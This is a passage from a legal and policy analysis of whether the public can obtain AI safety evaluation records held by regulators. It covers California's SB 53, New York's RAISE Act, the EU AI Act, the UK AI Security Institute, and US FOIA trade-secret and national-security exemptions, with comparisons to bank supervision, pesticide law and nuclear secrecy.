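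The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted version, and if they ask for access to the report, the act entitles them only to a redacted copy. The act exempts any unredacted audit report in their possession, along with the auditor's notes and work papers, from the Illinois Freedom of Information Act, though they may never receive an unredacted report. A legislature copying the audit requirement should give the regulator the full report, since otherwise only the auditor can tell whether the company's redactions are fair.

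### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers to give regulators far more. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, including test results, and supply it on request to the European Commission's AI Office. Developers of the most capable models, which the act classes as posing "systemic risk", must also evaluate them and report serious incidents.

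Article 91 lets the Commission demand this documentation and any further information it needs to judge whether a developer is complying. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the developer's answers are insufficient or a systemic risk needs investigating. The Commission can demand access to the model for these evaluations, including its source code. Since August 2026, it has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

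A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in 2025, adds detail. Developers that sign its safety chapter send the AI Office their full framework and a report on each model, including at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The office therefore receives some of the transcripts that system cards mostly leave out, and no US state law requires developers to provide these to regulators. Developers publish only summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove sensitive material from these summaries.

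Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, security interests and the effectiveness of its own investigations. But the Act does not exempt these files from Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's general access law, which covers every document the Commission has drawn up or received and still holds. Any EU citizen or resident can request a document without giving a reason. The Commission has 15 working days to answer and can extend the deadline by another 15.

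The Commission must refuse a request for a document if release would undermine public security. It must also refuse if release would undermine a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. It must release any parts of the document that these exceptions don't cover.

The main legal dispute will likely be over whether the Commission must read each document before refusing to release it. EU courts have let it presume that releasing files from merger and cartel investigations would do harm, and the same presumption would be convenient for it in AI cases. A requester's best counterargument is that a routine model report is not an investigation file. The case for a presumption would be stronger for records from an Article 92 evaluation, at least until the evaluation is over, so it would help to request the routine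 report separately.

### The United Kingdom

Britain has no law requiring developers to submit frontier models for testing, so the AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with them. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which the Freedom of Information Act 2000 covers. Anyone can therefore request the institute's records and should get an answer within 20 working days.

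The department can most easily refuse a request under section 41, which covers information given in confidence. The section doesn't require the usual public interest test, although courts consider the public interest when deciding whether a disclosure would breach confidence. It covers only information that the department obtained from someone else, such as a developer's technical notes. The institute's own scores and conclusions fit much less well because its staff produced them, though a developer could argue that they reveal details it had shared in confidence.

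To withhold its own findings, the department would probably have to rely on the exemptions for commercial interests (section 43) or national security (section 24). Both require it to weigh the public interest in release. Section 23, which protects information that came from or relates to GCHQ and other security bodies, does not. A careful requester would ask for the institute's final report separately from the developer's papers and any exchange with the intelligence agencies. After an internal review, a requester can complain to the Information Commissioner, who can order disclosure. The requester can appeal the Commissioner's decision to a tribunal.

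| Law or body | What the public sees | What only officials receive | Can an access request reach the officials' copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frameworks and summaries of risk assessments | Internal-use risk summaries and incident reports | No, although related correspondence may be open |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same, with more detailed frameworks | Much the same | Almost certainly not |
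| Illinois's act, with audits from 2028 | Much the same, plus redacted audit reports | Internal-use risk summaries and incident reports | No |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where necessary | Full frameworks and model reports, incident reports, and anything the Commission demands | Possibly, subject to broad exceptions |
| UK AI Security Institute | What the institute and developers choose to publish | Whatever developers share, plus the institute's own results | Possibly, with a better chance for the institute's own findings |

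### Records that a regulator demands

A regulator can sometimes get evaluation records without an AI law. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, which a company could violate by misstating how well it tested a model. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the FTC sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

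These demands could reach internal memos and transcripts that no state law makes a developer file. But the public can't use FOIA to get what the companies hand over. Section 21 of the Federal Trade Commission Act exempts material that the agency obtains by compulsion in an investigation of possible lawbreaking, or that a company gives voluntarily to avoid a formal demand. FOIA recognizes such secrecy statutes through Exemption 3, so a requester can't get a document released by showing that it is harmless.

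Outsiders are more likely to get information from the proceedings around an investigation than from the investigation itself. If a company asks the FTC to cancel or narrow a demand, the agency normally publishes the petition and its ruling, which can reveal what the agency wanted. If the agency brings a case, its complaint becomes public, usually with some of the evidence. The FTC can also order companies to supply information for a general study and then publish the findings. In January 2025, its staff published such a report on partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies, drawing on confidential answers from firms including OpenAI and Anthropic.

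### Does secrecy produce better reports?

The usual model for confidential reporting is bank supervision. Examiners read a bank's loan files, question its managers and grade its condition. The bank normally may not publish even its own grade, and FOIA's Exemption 8 protects the examination records from mandatory disclosure. In *Consumers Union v. Heimann* (1978), the D.C. Circuit gave two reasons for that protection: a frank report might undermine confidence in a bank that could otherwise have survived, and secrecy encourages bank employees to cooperate with examiners.

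Bank runs have no close parallel in AI, because a model does not become more dangerous when people lose confidence in it. Publishing a weakness in a model's safeguards could help someone exploit it, but that justifies removing the details of the weakness rather than withholding the whole report.

The argument about cooperation is stronger, especially where testing is voluntary, as it is in Britain and under the US government's framework for reviewing models before release. A developer that expects its private remarks to become public can stop sharing them. Arnold and Llerena also warned that a poorly designed reporting duty can discourage testing. If a company must report only the risk assessments it carries out, it has a reason to carry out fewer. They recommended minimum requirements for what companies assess and clear rules on confidentiality.

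California keeps developers' filings confidential but gives regulators little of the access that makes confidentiality worthwhile. A bank examiner can demand the underlying files, but SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services a summary written by the developer and no power to inspect the developer's records. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law as trusting companies to manage risks while empowering government bodies to verify their claims. So far the law relies much more on trust than on verification. If a developer wants blanket secrecy for a filing, legislators could reasonably ask for test results and transcripts in return.

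Keeping bank examinations secret is also easier to justify because the law requires much other information about banks to be published. American banks file detailed quarterly financial statements that anyone can read, and the Federal Reserve publishes stress-test results for individual large banks. Investors can therefore form their own view of a bank without seeing the examiner's notes. Outsiders have much less independent information about an unreleased AI model.

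The main danger of confidential supervision is that nobody notices when the supervisor is doing badly. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 with 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers had. The next month, the Federal Reserve released many of the confidential records with a review of its own work, which concluded that supervisors had failed to appreciate the bank's weaknesses as it grew and had not pushed hard enough to get known problems fixed. Depositors and the public could have used that information before the collapse, although publishing it might well have started the run sooner.

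### Checking the regulator

Legislators are the obvious people to check an AI regulator's work, but they need access to its files. At the August hearing in California, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with SB 53. The law allows the Office of Emergency Services to send incident reports to the legislature, but does not list internal-use summaries among the records it may share. It also requires the Office to restrict those summaries to staff with a specific need to know. Arnold and Llerena found these limits confusing, since the summaries may contain the information most relevant to national security. California could fix this by adding a named committee to the list of recipients, with rules on storage and quotation. The FTC can already give congressional committees the confidential records it obtains from companies.

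Auditors can look more closely than a committee can. California's State Auditor has broad access to state agencies' files, including confidential ones, and most large federal agencies have an inspector general who investigates their performance. For AI filings, an auditor could compare the summaries a regulator received with the questions the regulator asked about them. The auditor's report could reveal that officials left a warning unread for four months but omit the warning's contents.

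Anonymized summaries cost less but are a much weaker form of disclosure. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to report each year on incidents it has reviewed, without naming companies. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first report as due on January 1, 2027. So few companies run frontier models that any useful description of an incident may identify the developer, and officials may respond by removing almost everything. The report also covers only critical safety incidents, so the office need not disclose whether developers filed their internal-use summaries. New York's annual reports, which start in 2028, can include anything the issuing office considers relevant to frontier model safety.

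A better annual report would focus on the regulator's work. It could state how many filings were due, received and late, how long officials took to review them, how often they asked developers for more information, and what they did in response to the answers. These figures would show legislators whether officials were reading the filings, without revealing test questions or trade secrets.

The most useful precedent comes from banking. When a bank's failure costs the federal deposit insurance fund more than $50 million, the Federal Deposit Insurance Act requires the supervising agency's inspector general to investigate how the agency supervised it. Anyone can then request the report under FOIA. The agency may not redact it under Exemption 5, which normally protects internal deliberations, or withhold information about the bank under Exemption 8, but it may still protect trade secrets and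 customers' identities. An AI law could likewise keep a developer's filings confidential in ordinary times but guarantee a public account of what the regulator knew after a serious incident. The threshold for such an incident would have to be lower than the one in SB 53, which the Hugging Face breach would not have met.

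## Testing a trade-secret refusal

Once an agency holds an evaluation record, the developer's most likely objection to releasing it is that competitors would learn too much. FOIA's Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and the much larger category of "privileged or confidential" commercial or financial information from a person or company.

The D.C. Circuit defines a trade secret narrowly, according to the Department of Justice's guide to the exemption, as a secret, commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device that someone uses to make a product. In 2001 the court ruled that the physical features and performance of airbags were not trade secrets, because they concerned the finished product, not how companies made it. A model's score on a hacking test is also a fact about a finished product, so a developer that wants to keep it secret usually has to show that it is confidential commercial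 information.

### How "confidential" became easier to prove

Congress never defined "confidential". In *National Parks & Conservation Association v. Morton* (1974), a conservation group wanted the financial records of companies that ran concessions in national parks. The D.C. Circuit held that such records were confidential only if releasing them would probably either make it harder for the government to get necessary information in future or substantially harm the company's competitive position.

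The same court loosened that test in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), a case whose facts closely resemble today's voluntary AI testing. After the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear utilities set up an institute to study safety problems at their plants. The institute voluntarily gave its reports to the regulator, and an antinuclear group requested them. The court kept the 1974 test for information that companies had to submit. For information they volunteered, it asked only whether they would customarily release it to the public. The institute did not customarily release its reports, so they stayed secret.

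The US Supreme Court abandoned the 1974 test in 2019. A South Dakota newspaper, the *Argus Leader*, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much money each store took in food stamps. A trial judge ordered the figures released after finding that this could do the stores some competitive harm, but not substantial harm. The justices reversed by six votes to three. Justice Neil Gorsuch (2019) wrote for the majority in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* that the exemption doesn't mention competitive harm. He held that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and provides it under an assurance of privacy. Justice Stephen Breyer, who dissented in part, would have required genuine harm to the owner's business. He feared that the public would lose information for reasons "no better than convenience, skittishness, or bureaucratic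 inertia".

### What an agency has to show now

The Court did not decide whether the government's assurance is essential. The Department of Justice's *Step-by-Step Guide* tells agencies that they can manage without one, as long as nothing indicated that the government would publish the information. Combining that advice with the exemption's other requirements and the foreseeable-harm test gives five points that an agency generally has to establish:

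1. The information is commercial or financial in itself.
2. It came from outside the federal government.
3. The developer customarily and actually keeps it private.
4. The developer had no notice that the agency would publish it.
5. Release would foreseeably harm the developer's commercial or financial interests, or the law forbids release.

Companies can't use the exemption merely to avoid embarrassment, because the information withheld must be "commercial." In 2023 the D.C. Circuit considered the names of companies that had supplied a drug for federal executions. The government argued that the companies could lose business from the publicity, but the court held that the information must itself concern trade or profit. Varadarajan (2024), in *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets*, sees that ruling as one way to limit the damage from *Argus Leader*. In *Center for Investigative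 Reporting v. United States Department of Labor* (2025), the Ninth Circuit took a similar approach to contractors' reports on their staff. Judge Johnstone explained that headcounts by job, sex and race did not reveal what the contractors sold or earned. By the same reasoning, the number of people on a developer's safety team might not be commercial, but test results for a product on sale almost certainly are, because courts have long treated manufacturers' safety data as commercial.

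When the government does the testing, it is harder to say whether it "obtained" the results from the developer. In a 1969 case about official tests of hearing aids, a federal court reasoned that only the hearing aids had come from outside, because government staff had produced the data with their own equipment. On that view, an agency's own AI test scores would fall outside Exemption 4. But in 2004 an appeals court treated inspectors' notes on the weight, color and sugar content of raisins as information obtained from the raisin company. A developer would cite the raisin case, but a requester citing the hearing-aid case has the better argument where the agency designed the test.

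An agency can withhold even its own comments if they would reveal a company's confidential information. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved Boeing's changes and let the aircraft fly again. A passengers' group requested the documents behind that decision. The FAA found more than 100 and withheld or redacted most of them, including some of its own comments. In *Flyers Rights Education Fund v. Federal Aviation Administration*, Judge David Tatel (2023) upheld the refusal because the comments would have revealed Boeing's technical data and its methods of proving compliance. He added that agencies can often release their analysis without exposing the company's data. An agency reviewing an AI model could make that separation easier by putting its conclusions in one document and the developer's technical details in another.

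The passengers' group also argued that Boeing had given up any claim to secrecy when its chief executive promised "the most open book the world has ever seen", but the court wanted an explicit statement that the FAA would disclose these documents. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* confirms that a clear notice of publication can defeat confidentiality. So before the developer hands anything over, an agency that wants to publish test scores should state in writing which ones it will publish.

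### The harm that release must cause

The justices did not discuss the foreseeable-harm test in *Argus Leader*, which began before the test took effect. The leading case on how that test applies alongside the ruling concerns Exondys 51, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease. Every FDA team that reviewed the application had recommended against approval because of weaknesses in the manufacturer's studies, two of which involved the same twelve patients. The head of the FDA's drug center overruled them in 2016. Charles Seife, a journalism professor, requested the records. The FDA released more than 45,000 pages but redacted parts of the study reports.

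In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), the government argued that losing confidentiality was itself the harm. Judge Denny Chin rejected that argument because it would make every release of confidential information harmful, so the harm test would add nothing. An agency must instead show harm to the commercial or financial interests of the company that supplied the information.

Seife still lost. An executive at the manufacturer, Sarepta, described how rivals could use the details to take shortcuts in their own research and predict the company's plans. Seife's own expert conceded that the study results had "small incremental value to competitors", and the court did not require the harm to be large. It also held that FOIA has no exception for cases where release would serve public health. A requester seeking a withheld AI evaluation result therefore can't win by showing that it matters to public safety.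 The requester has to show that release would do the developer no real commercial harm, preferably with evidence from someone who knows the market.

Seife also argued that much of the withheld material was already public, but he did not identify which data were public when he filed his request. Someone requesting AI test results should attach the developer's published scores for similar tests, with their dates. An agency can also lose for lack of evidence. *Court opinions issued Aug. 5, 2022* (Blutstein, 2022) records a ruling against the Department of Agriculture, which had submitted no admissible evidence that Exemption 4 protected records about meat plants during the pandemic.

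### Why voluntary evaluations are easy to withhold

Developers mostly give US agencies their evaluations by agreement and usually expect confidentiality in return. That arrangement satisfies both parts of the *Argus Leader* test. Even without a promise of confidentiality, trial judges in Washington still apply *Critical Mass* to information that companies volunteer.

An August 2026 decision shows how far this protection can extend. Tyson Foods had asked the Department of Agriculture to approve a "climate friendly" label for its Brazen Beef brand, and an environmental group requested Tyson's method for counting emissions. In *Environmental Working Group v. Food Safety and Inspection Service* (2026), published by LAW.co, Judge Amit Mehta treated Tyson's submission as voluntary even though the company wanted the government's approval in return. He therefore did not require proof that the department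 had promised secrecy. A developer that submits test results to win a government contract or endorsement could make the same argument.

Mehta also held that the harm was foreseeable even though Tyson had since settled another lawsuit by agreeing not to make certain climate claims for five years unless experts substantiated them. Tyson could still use the work later, and competitors could copy it. An AI developer could make the same argument about tests of a model it had shelved.

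### The developer's right to object and to sue

Under a 1987 executive order, agencies generally notify a developer before releasing information that may be confidential, and consider its objections. In the workforce case, the Department of Labor released the reports of contractors that did not object and withheld 16,755 reports from 4,141 that did. The appeals court ordered it to release those too, because an objection doesn't make information commercial. The FAA handled Boeing's objections more carefully by having its experts check them, and Boeing withdrew the ones the experts disputed.

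If an agency decides to release a record over the company's objection, the company can file what lawyers call a reverse FOIA suit to stop it. Chrysler tried this in the 1970s with records it had supplied as a federal contractor. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court held that FOIA's exemptions allow agencies to withhold records but do not require them to, so a company can't use FOIA itself to block release. It can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging agency decisions, and argue that release would violate the Trade Secrets Act. That statute makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose business secrets without legal authority.

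The Department of Justice's *Discretionary Disclosure and Exemption 4* (1985) describes the Trade Secrets Act as covering the same sort of information as Exemption 4. The foreseeable-harm test does not apply when the law forbids release, so if a court treated the Trade Secrets Act as such a law, an agency could withhold nearly all confidential business information without showing harm. Chin's court did not need to decide this question. A legislature that copies FOIA should settle it by stating that officials may lawfully release evaluation records unless release would cause the specified harm.

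Companies can also join a case to defend an agency's refusal, or take over the defense if the agency stops. When the Department of Agriculture did not appeal its loss to the *Argus Leader*, a grocers' trade association appealed and won. These disputes can take years. Seife filed his request in December 2016, and the appeals court ruled in August 2022.

### Laws that open health and safety studies

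The Toxic Substances Control Act protects business secrets in the files of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), but it does not protect health and safety studies of chemicals that are on the market or subject to testing or notification requirements. These studies include the underlying data. The public can therefore see what a chemical did to laboratory animals, while manufacturing processes and the proportions of a mixture stay secret. Since 2016, companies have generally had to justify their other secrecy claims, most of which expire after ten years unless renewed.

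US pesticide law lets the public see the objectives, methods, results and significance of tests on registered pesticides. It protects manufacturing and quality-control processes and the identity of added inert ingredients, but the EPA can disclose these if necessary to prevent an unreasonable risk to health or the environment. The law also restricts access for businesses that make or sell pesticides abroad, so people requesting the data must declare that they are not acting for such a business.

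Monsanto had spent more than $23 million on the health and environmental data it submitted under that law, and argued that disclosure would take its property without compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution. But whether disclosure was a taking depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto handed over the data:

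- Before October 1972, the law promised no confidentiality, so Monsanto had no reasonable expectation of it.
- From then until September 1978, the law promised to protect data that a company had marked as trade secrets. Disclosing that data could be a taking, for which the government would have to pay.
- After September 1978, the law told companies that the EPA could disclose health and safety data. A company that submitted data to get its product registered had accepted that condition.

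A legislature can therefore require disclosure of AI safety tests with much less risk if it announces the rule in advance than if it applies the rule to tests that a developer already submitted under a promise of secrecy.

xAI is testing these limits in a lawsuit over a Californian law that requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data, including for models released as far back as 2022. xAI calls this an unconstitutional taking. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, doubts that a high-level summary would reveal a trade secret, but considers California's position weaker for the older models, because developers can no longer avoid the duty by staying out of the market. In March a judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues, as PPC Land reported in *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data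 law* (2026). IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* notes that the case has gone to an appeals court.

Hattingh thinks SB 53 and the RAISE Act are safer from such challenges because they address catastrophic risks and let companies withhold trade secrets. The trade-secret exemption also makes them less useful to the public. The chemical and pesticide laws offer a better compromise because they specify which information a company can't keep secret.

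### The European and British tests

The EU's Court of Justice reached nearly the opposite result from *Seife* in a case about the same disease. PTC Therapeutics had submitted a clinical study report to the European Medicines Agency when it sought approval for Translarna, its drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. In 2015 the agency decided to release the report under the EU's general access law. It redacted some details, including batch numbers, the method of measuring drug concentration, references to discussions with the FDA about the trial's design, and dates that could identify patients. PTC wanted to keep the whole report secret.

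In *PTC Therapeutics International v European Medicines Agency* (2020), the court upheld the release. The agency did not have to presume that such reports were confidential, and PTC had not explained how releasing particular passages would harm it. The company had to show a reasonably foreseeable risk, not a hypothetical one. Advocate General Gerard Hogan, who advised the court, had recommended the opposite outcome. The ruling also leaves some room for secrecy in AI cases, because it lets institutions examine each document but doesn't forbid them to rely on a general presumption of confidentiality.

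Under Britain's public interest test, which has no equivalent in Exemption 4, an authority may have to release even a trade secret. The closest British example to a request for AI test data may be the dispute over PACE, a large trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome. Queen Mary University of London refused to release anonymized results for individual patients, citing its commercial interests among other grounds. In 2016 a tribunal ordered their release by a majority and found a strong public interest in it. The requester and several colleagues then applied the definition of recovery in the trial's original plan, and the recovery rate for the two favored treatments fell from about 22% to 7% or less. If an AI developer changed its danger thresholds after seeing its test results, outsiders with the data could likewise check the results against the original thresholds.

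### Four items from an evaluation file

Suppose a developer has voluntarily given a US agency a file, and a requester asks for a capability score, the test method, the model's architecture (the design of its neural network) and the rate at which its safeguards failed.

The capability score is not a trade secret, because it describes performance. It is probably commercial information, so the dispute would depend on whether the developer customarily keeps such scores private. Anthropic has published its model's scores on two virology tasks, so it would struggle to argue that the next model's scores on the same tasks are customarily private. A developer that has never published a particular type of score would have a much stronger claim.

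Test methods are harder to classify, and the Tyson decision helps developers. Mehta treated the emissions method as a trade secret because Tyson used it to produce the beef, not just to assess it afterward. A developer that uses a test to choose its training data could argue that the test is part of how it makes the model. If it runs the test only on the finished model, the airbag ruling is a better guide. The developer may still be able to withhold the method as confidential commercial information, as Boeing did.

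Architecture is the easiest item to protect as a trade secret because it is a design for making the product, and neither the chemical nor the pesticide rule would require disclosure of an equivalent industrial process.

The safeguard failure rate should be the easiest result to obtain after a score that the developer already publishes. A rival could learn almost nothing about how to build a better filter from a rate of 3%. The rate might alarm customers, but requesters have a good argument, based on the D.C. Circuit's execution-drug ruling, that public criticism is not the kind of harm the exemption covers. The prompts that defeated the safeguards may need protection because they are hazardous, which is a separate ground from commercial secrecy.

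| Item | FOIA, if the developer volunteered it | A rule like the one for pesticides | EU and UK access laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability score | Open if the developer publishes similar scores, otherwise probably secret | Open | Probably open |
| Test method | Mostly secret beyond what is already public | Mostly open | Partly open |
| Architecture | Secret | Secret | Almost certainly secret |
| Safeguard failure rate | Possibly open, since commercial harm is hard to show | Open | Probably open |

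### Would results reveal a developer's research plans?

Even a score alone could help a rival. A series of results from unreleased models might show that a company had found a better way to train AI to do research, and competitors could then move staff and computing power into the same area. Sarepta successfully made this kind of argument about its future studies. xAI says that California's training-data law "hands competitors a roadmap", according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*.

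But developers already publish much of this information. Anthropic and OpenAI report results on biology, hacking and automated research, and both have published the kind of training-data summary that xAI is resisting. Once a model is on sale, rivals can run many capability tests on it themselves. A developer that objects to releasing one more score should have to explain what a competitor would learn from it that they couldn't learn from the system card or the model.

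This reply is weaker for models that the developer has not released, versions without safeguards, and detailed results on individual tasks. Rivals can't reproduce those tests, and the results are more likely to show which research is working. A delay would work better than a ban like the one on releasing pesticide data to foreign producers, because anyone can pass on a published AI score. The law could make scores and failure rates public when a model goes on sale, or after a fixed period if the model is used only inside the company. Six months might be enough to protect a research lead while the results were still useful to the public, whereas the ten years that apply to most chemical secrets would be far too long for AI.

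## Testing a national-security refusal of a dangerous-capability finding

Outside evidence rarely defeats a national-security claim, although market evidence can defeat a trade-secret claim, because judges mostly accept the government's prediction of harm to national security. A requester is more likely to win by showing that the agency had no power to classify the record or broke the classification rules.

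FOIA's Exemption 1 protects only information that an agency has properly classified under criteria that the president sets. Those criteria are in the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which is still in force. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which oversees classification across the government, issued new guidance under the order in August 2026, as its *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) explains.

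### The conditions for classifying a finding

An agency must meet all four of the order's conditions:

1. An official with the authority to classify makes the decision.
2. The government owns or controls the information, or someone produced it by or for the government.
3. The information pertains to at least one of eight listed subjects.
4. The official determines that unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

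The order's list of classifiable subjects will rarely help a requester challenge a refusal. It includes weapons of mass destruction, scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the "vulnerabilities or capabilities" of systems relating to national security. Most dangerous-capability findings fit one of these. The information only has to "pertain" to a listed subject, and the D.C. Circuit has remarked that this is not a very demanding verb. The list also includes information from foreign governments, and the order presumes that unauthorized disclosure of such information causes damage. If the UK AI Security Institute shared a result with a US agency in confidence, a requester might have a better chance of getting it by asking in the UK.

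The order forbids officials to classify information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, prevent embarrassment, restrain competition, or delay the release of something that needs no protection. They also may not classify basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security. So an agency that approved a model and later found it had missed a dangerous ability could not classify the finding just to hide its mistake. But proving that motive is difficult. In 2018 a federal judge held that even embarrassing passages stay secret if the agency has a separate, valid reason for classifying them. Officials also should not classify information when there is significant doubt about the need, but the order makes this rule unenforceable in court.

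An agency may classify a record even after someone requests it, and according to the Department of Justice, it doesn't have to explain what changed. But it must decide document by document, under the direction of the agency's head, its deputy head or the senior official in charge of classification. The State Department lost part of a 2018 case over the requirement for senior direction. The judge accepted the late classification of documents where the responsible under secretary had heard about the decisions and could have objected, but rejected it where the department said only that it would inform him in the future. A requester should therefore ask who classified a finding and when.

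Officials must also set a date or event that ends the secrecy. If they can't choose an earlier one, the secrecy lasts ten years by default, and they can extend it to 25. Either period is very long for a finding about an AI model.

### When the finding belongs to a company

A developer that tests its own model at its own expense owns the results, and the government generally can't classify them. If the developer sends an agency a copy, officials may argue that they now control the information. But the classification order defines control as the originating agency's power to regulate access to information, which fits poorly with a report that the developer wrote and can still publish. In 2016 a federal judge in New York let the US trade office withhold its draft negotiating proposals but not proposals from the private sector. An agency's own analysis of a developer's report is much easier to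 classify because government staff produced it.

A government contractor, licensee or grantee that produces information it believes needs classifying must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. A developer testing a model under a defense contract could therefore lose the freedom to publish its results. If a legislature introduces licenses for frontier models, it should say whether this procedure covers test results, since every developer would then be a licensee.

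Tests that the government designs and runs meet the ownership condition from the start. A June 2026 White House order directed agencies to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities. A developer whose staff are cleared to see the results could challenge the classification inside the government, and the order forbids retaliation for doing so.

Nuclear weapons are the main exception to the ownership condition. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts "all data" on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, no matter who produced it, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because no official has to classify it. An agency would withhold it under FOIA's Exemption 3, which covers information that another statute keeps secret.

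The government tried to enforce that rule against *The Progressive*, a political monthly in Wisconsin, in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). The magazine planned to publish an article by Howard Morland about how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and said he had used public sources and interviews. Judge Robert Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner. He blocked publication, fearing that a mistake could "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". Six months later a Madison newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article. No appeals court ever decided whether the government may treat a private citizen's ideas as secret from the moment they are created.

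The Atomic Energy Act could cover a transcript in which a model correctly explains part of a weapon's design, or the answer key that testers use to grade it. It is harder to argue that the Act covers a bare score, which contains no design information. Developers have still been cautious. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic said it left nuclear testing of the model to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the federal agency that maintains the US nuclear stockpile, and did not publish the results.

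No comparable law makes private findings about biology or hacking secret from the moment they are created. To write one, legislators would have to define the secret subject before anyone knew which results were dangerous. A broad definition would cover reassuring results too, and could stop developers from publishing the warnings they now put in system cards. The law would also be hard to enforce once a model was on sale, because outsiders could repeat many of the tests, much as other people worked out for themselves what Morland had written.

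### What happens in court

An agency defending a refusal files a sworn statement from an official with authority to classify. The official describes the records, names the subject listed in the executive order on classification that covers them, and explains the damage that release could do. The judge checks whether the official followed the order's procedures and whether the explanation is "logical and plausible". The agency must put as much as it can on the public record. If a full public explanation would reveal the secret, the judge can then read a classified version without the requester's lawyer present. The D.C. Circuit regards a judge's review of the withheld records as a last resort.

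Few refusals fail at these steps. Officials can usually fix a missing classification mark by reviewing the document again. The D.C. Circuit wrote in 2007 that an agency needs "little proof or explanation" beyond a plausible claim that it classified the information properly. The foreseeable-harm test adds little, since officials must already expect damage before they classify anything.

Judges also give little weight to experts outside the classifying agency. The Department of Justice lists cases in which courts rejected the views of a retired admiral and of a former ambassador who had written some of the disputed records. A leading AI scientist who swore that a test score was harmless would probably do no better. Courts defer to officials because officials can see all the relevant intelligence and judges can't. That is a sensible reason to defer on how a foreign government might react, but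 less so on whether publishing a virology score would give anyone useful knowledge of virology.

Requesters sometimes win. A journalist seeking records about Guantánamo Bay showed in 2018 that the Defense Department had wrongly classified detainees' reactions to being told they were being moved, although the judge upheld the secrecy of much else. In 1987 the D.C. Circuit criticized a trial judge for deferring to the FBI on information more than 35 years old, even though the classification order then in force presumed that anything over 20 years old should be declassified. But appeals courts also correct judges who are too skeptical of the government's claims. In 2013 the D.C. Circuit reversed a judge who had doubted that releasing a document on trade negotiations would make future talks harder.

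Good statistics on national-security claims alone are scarce. The law professor Paul Verkuil found in 2002 that trial judges had reversed agencies in only about a tenth of FOIA cases during the 1990s, although the law requires judges to decide them afresh. His figure covers every exemption, and the rate for classified records is probably lower.

Officials reviewing one another's decisions have been more willing to disagree. Instead of using FOIA, someone who can identify a classified document may ask the agency to review it for declassification and then appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. In its first two decades, the panel released most of the documents it decided on, in whole or in part. This may be because its members have security clearances and can assess the danger themselves. The drawback is delay. ISOO put the backlog at more than 1,200 appeals in August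 2026, over half of them filed because an agency had missed a deadline. Requesters also have to choose between this route and a lawsuit, because the panel is closed to them while the same information is being litigated.

### Refusing to confirm that a record exists

Sometimes an agency refuses to say whether it has a record. This is called a Glomar response, after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used in the 1970s to raise part of a sunken Soviet submarine. Judges accept it if admitting that the record exists could plausibly harm national security. The agency doesn't have to search for records or produce a Vaughn index, so the requester may never learn whether a test took place.

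An agency can't give a Glomar response about something it has officially acknowledged. In 2013 the D.C. Circuit rejected the CIA's refusal to confirm that it had any records on drone strikes, because the president, his counterterrorism adviser and the CIA's director had all discussed the subject publicly. To force the release of a record's contents on this ground, the requester must meet a stricter test by showing that the information matches an earlier official government disclosure and is no more detailed.

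These rules make the choice of agency important. The president's statements can bind every agency, but one department's statements don't normally bind another. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has published evaluations of several models, so it could hardly refuse to confirm that it tests AI. The National Security Agency, which belongs to a different department, could still refuse to say whether it had tested the same models. A developer's statement in a system card that the government tested its model doesn't count as official acknowledgment.

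### The argument from harmless pieces

Agencies also argue that facts that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Under the executive order, officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals a connection that the separate items don't, and that connection meets the usual conditions for classification. Courts go further under the mosaic theory, which lets an agency withhold a fact because an adversary could combine it with public information. In 2004, for example, a judge let the FBI withhold seemingly innocuous statistics because of what they might show alongside press reports and other disclosures.

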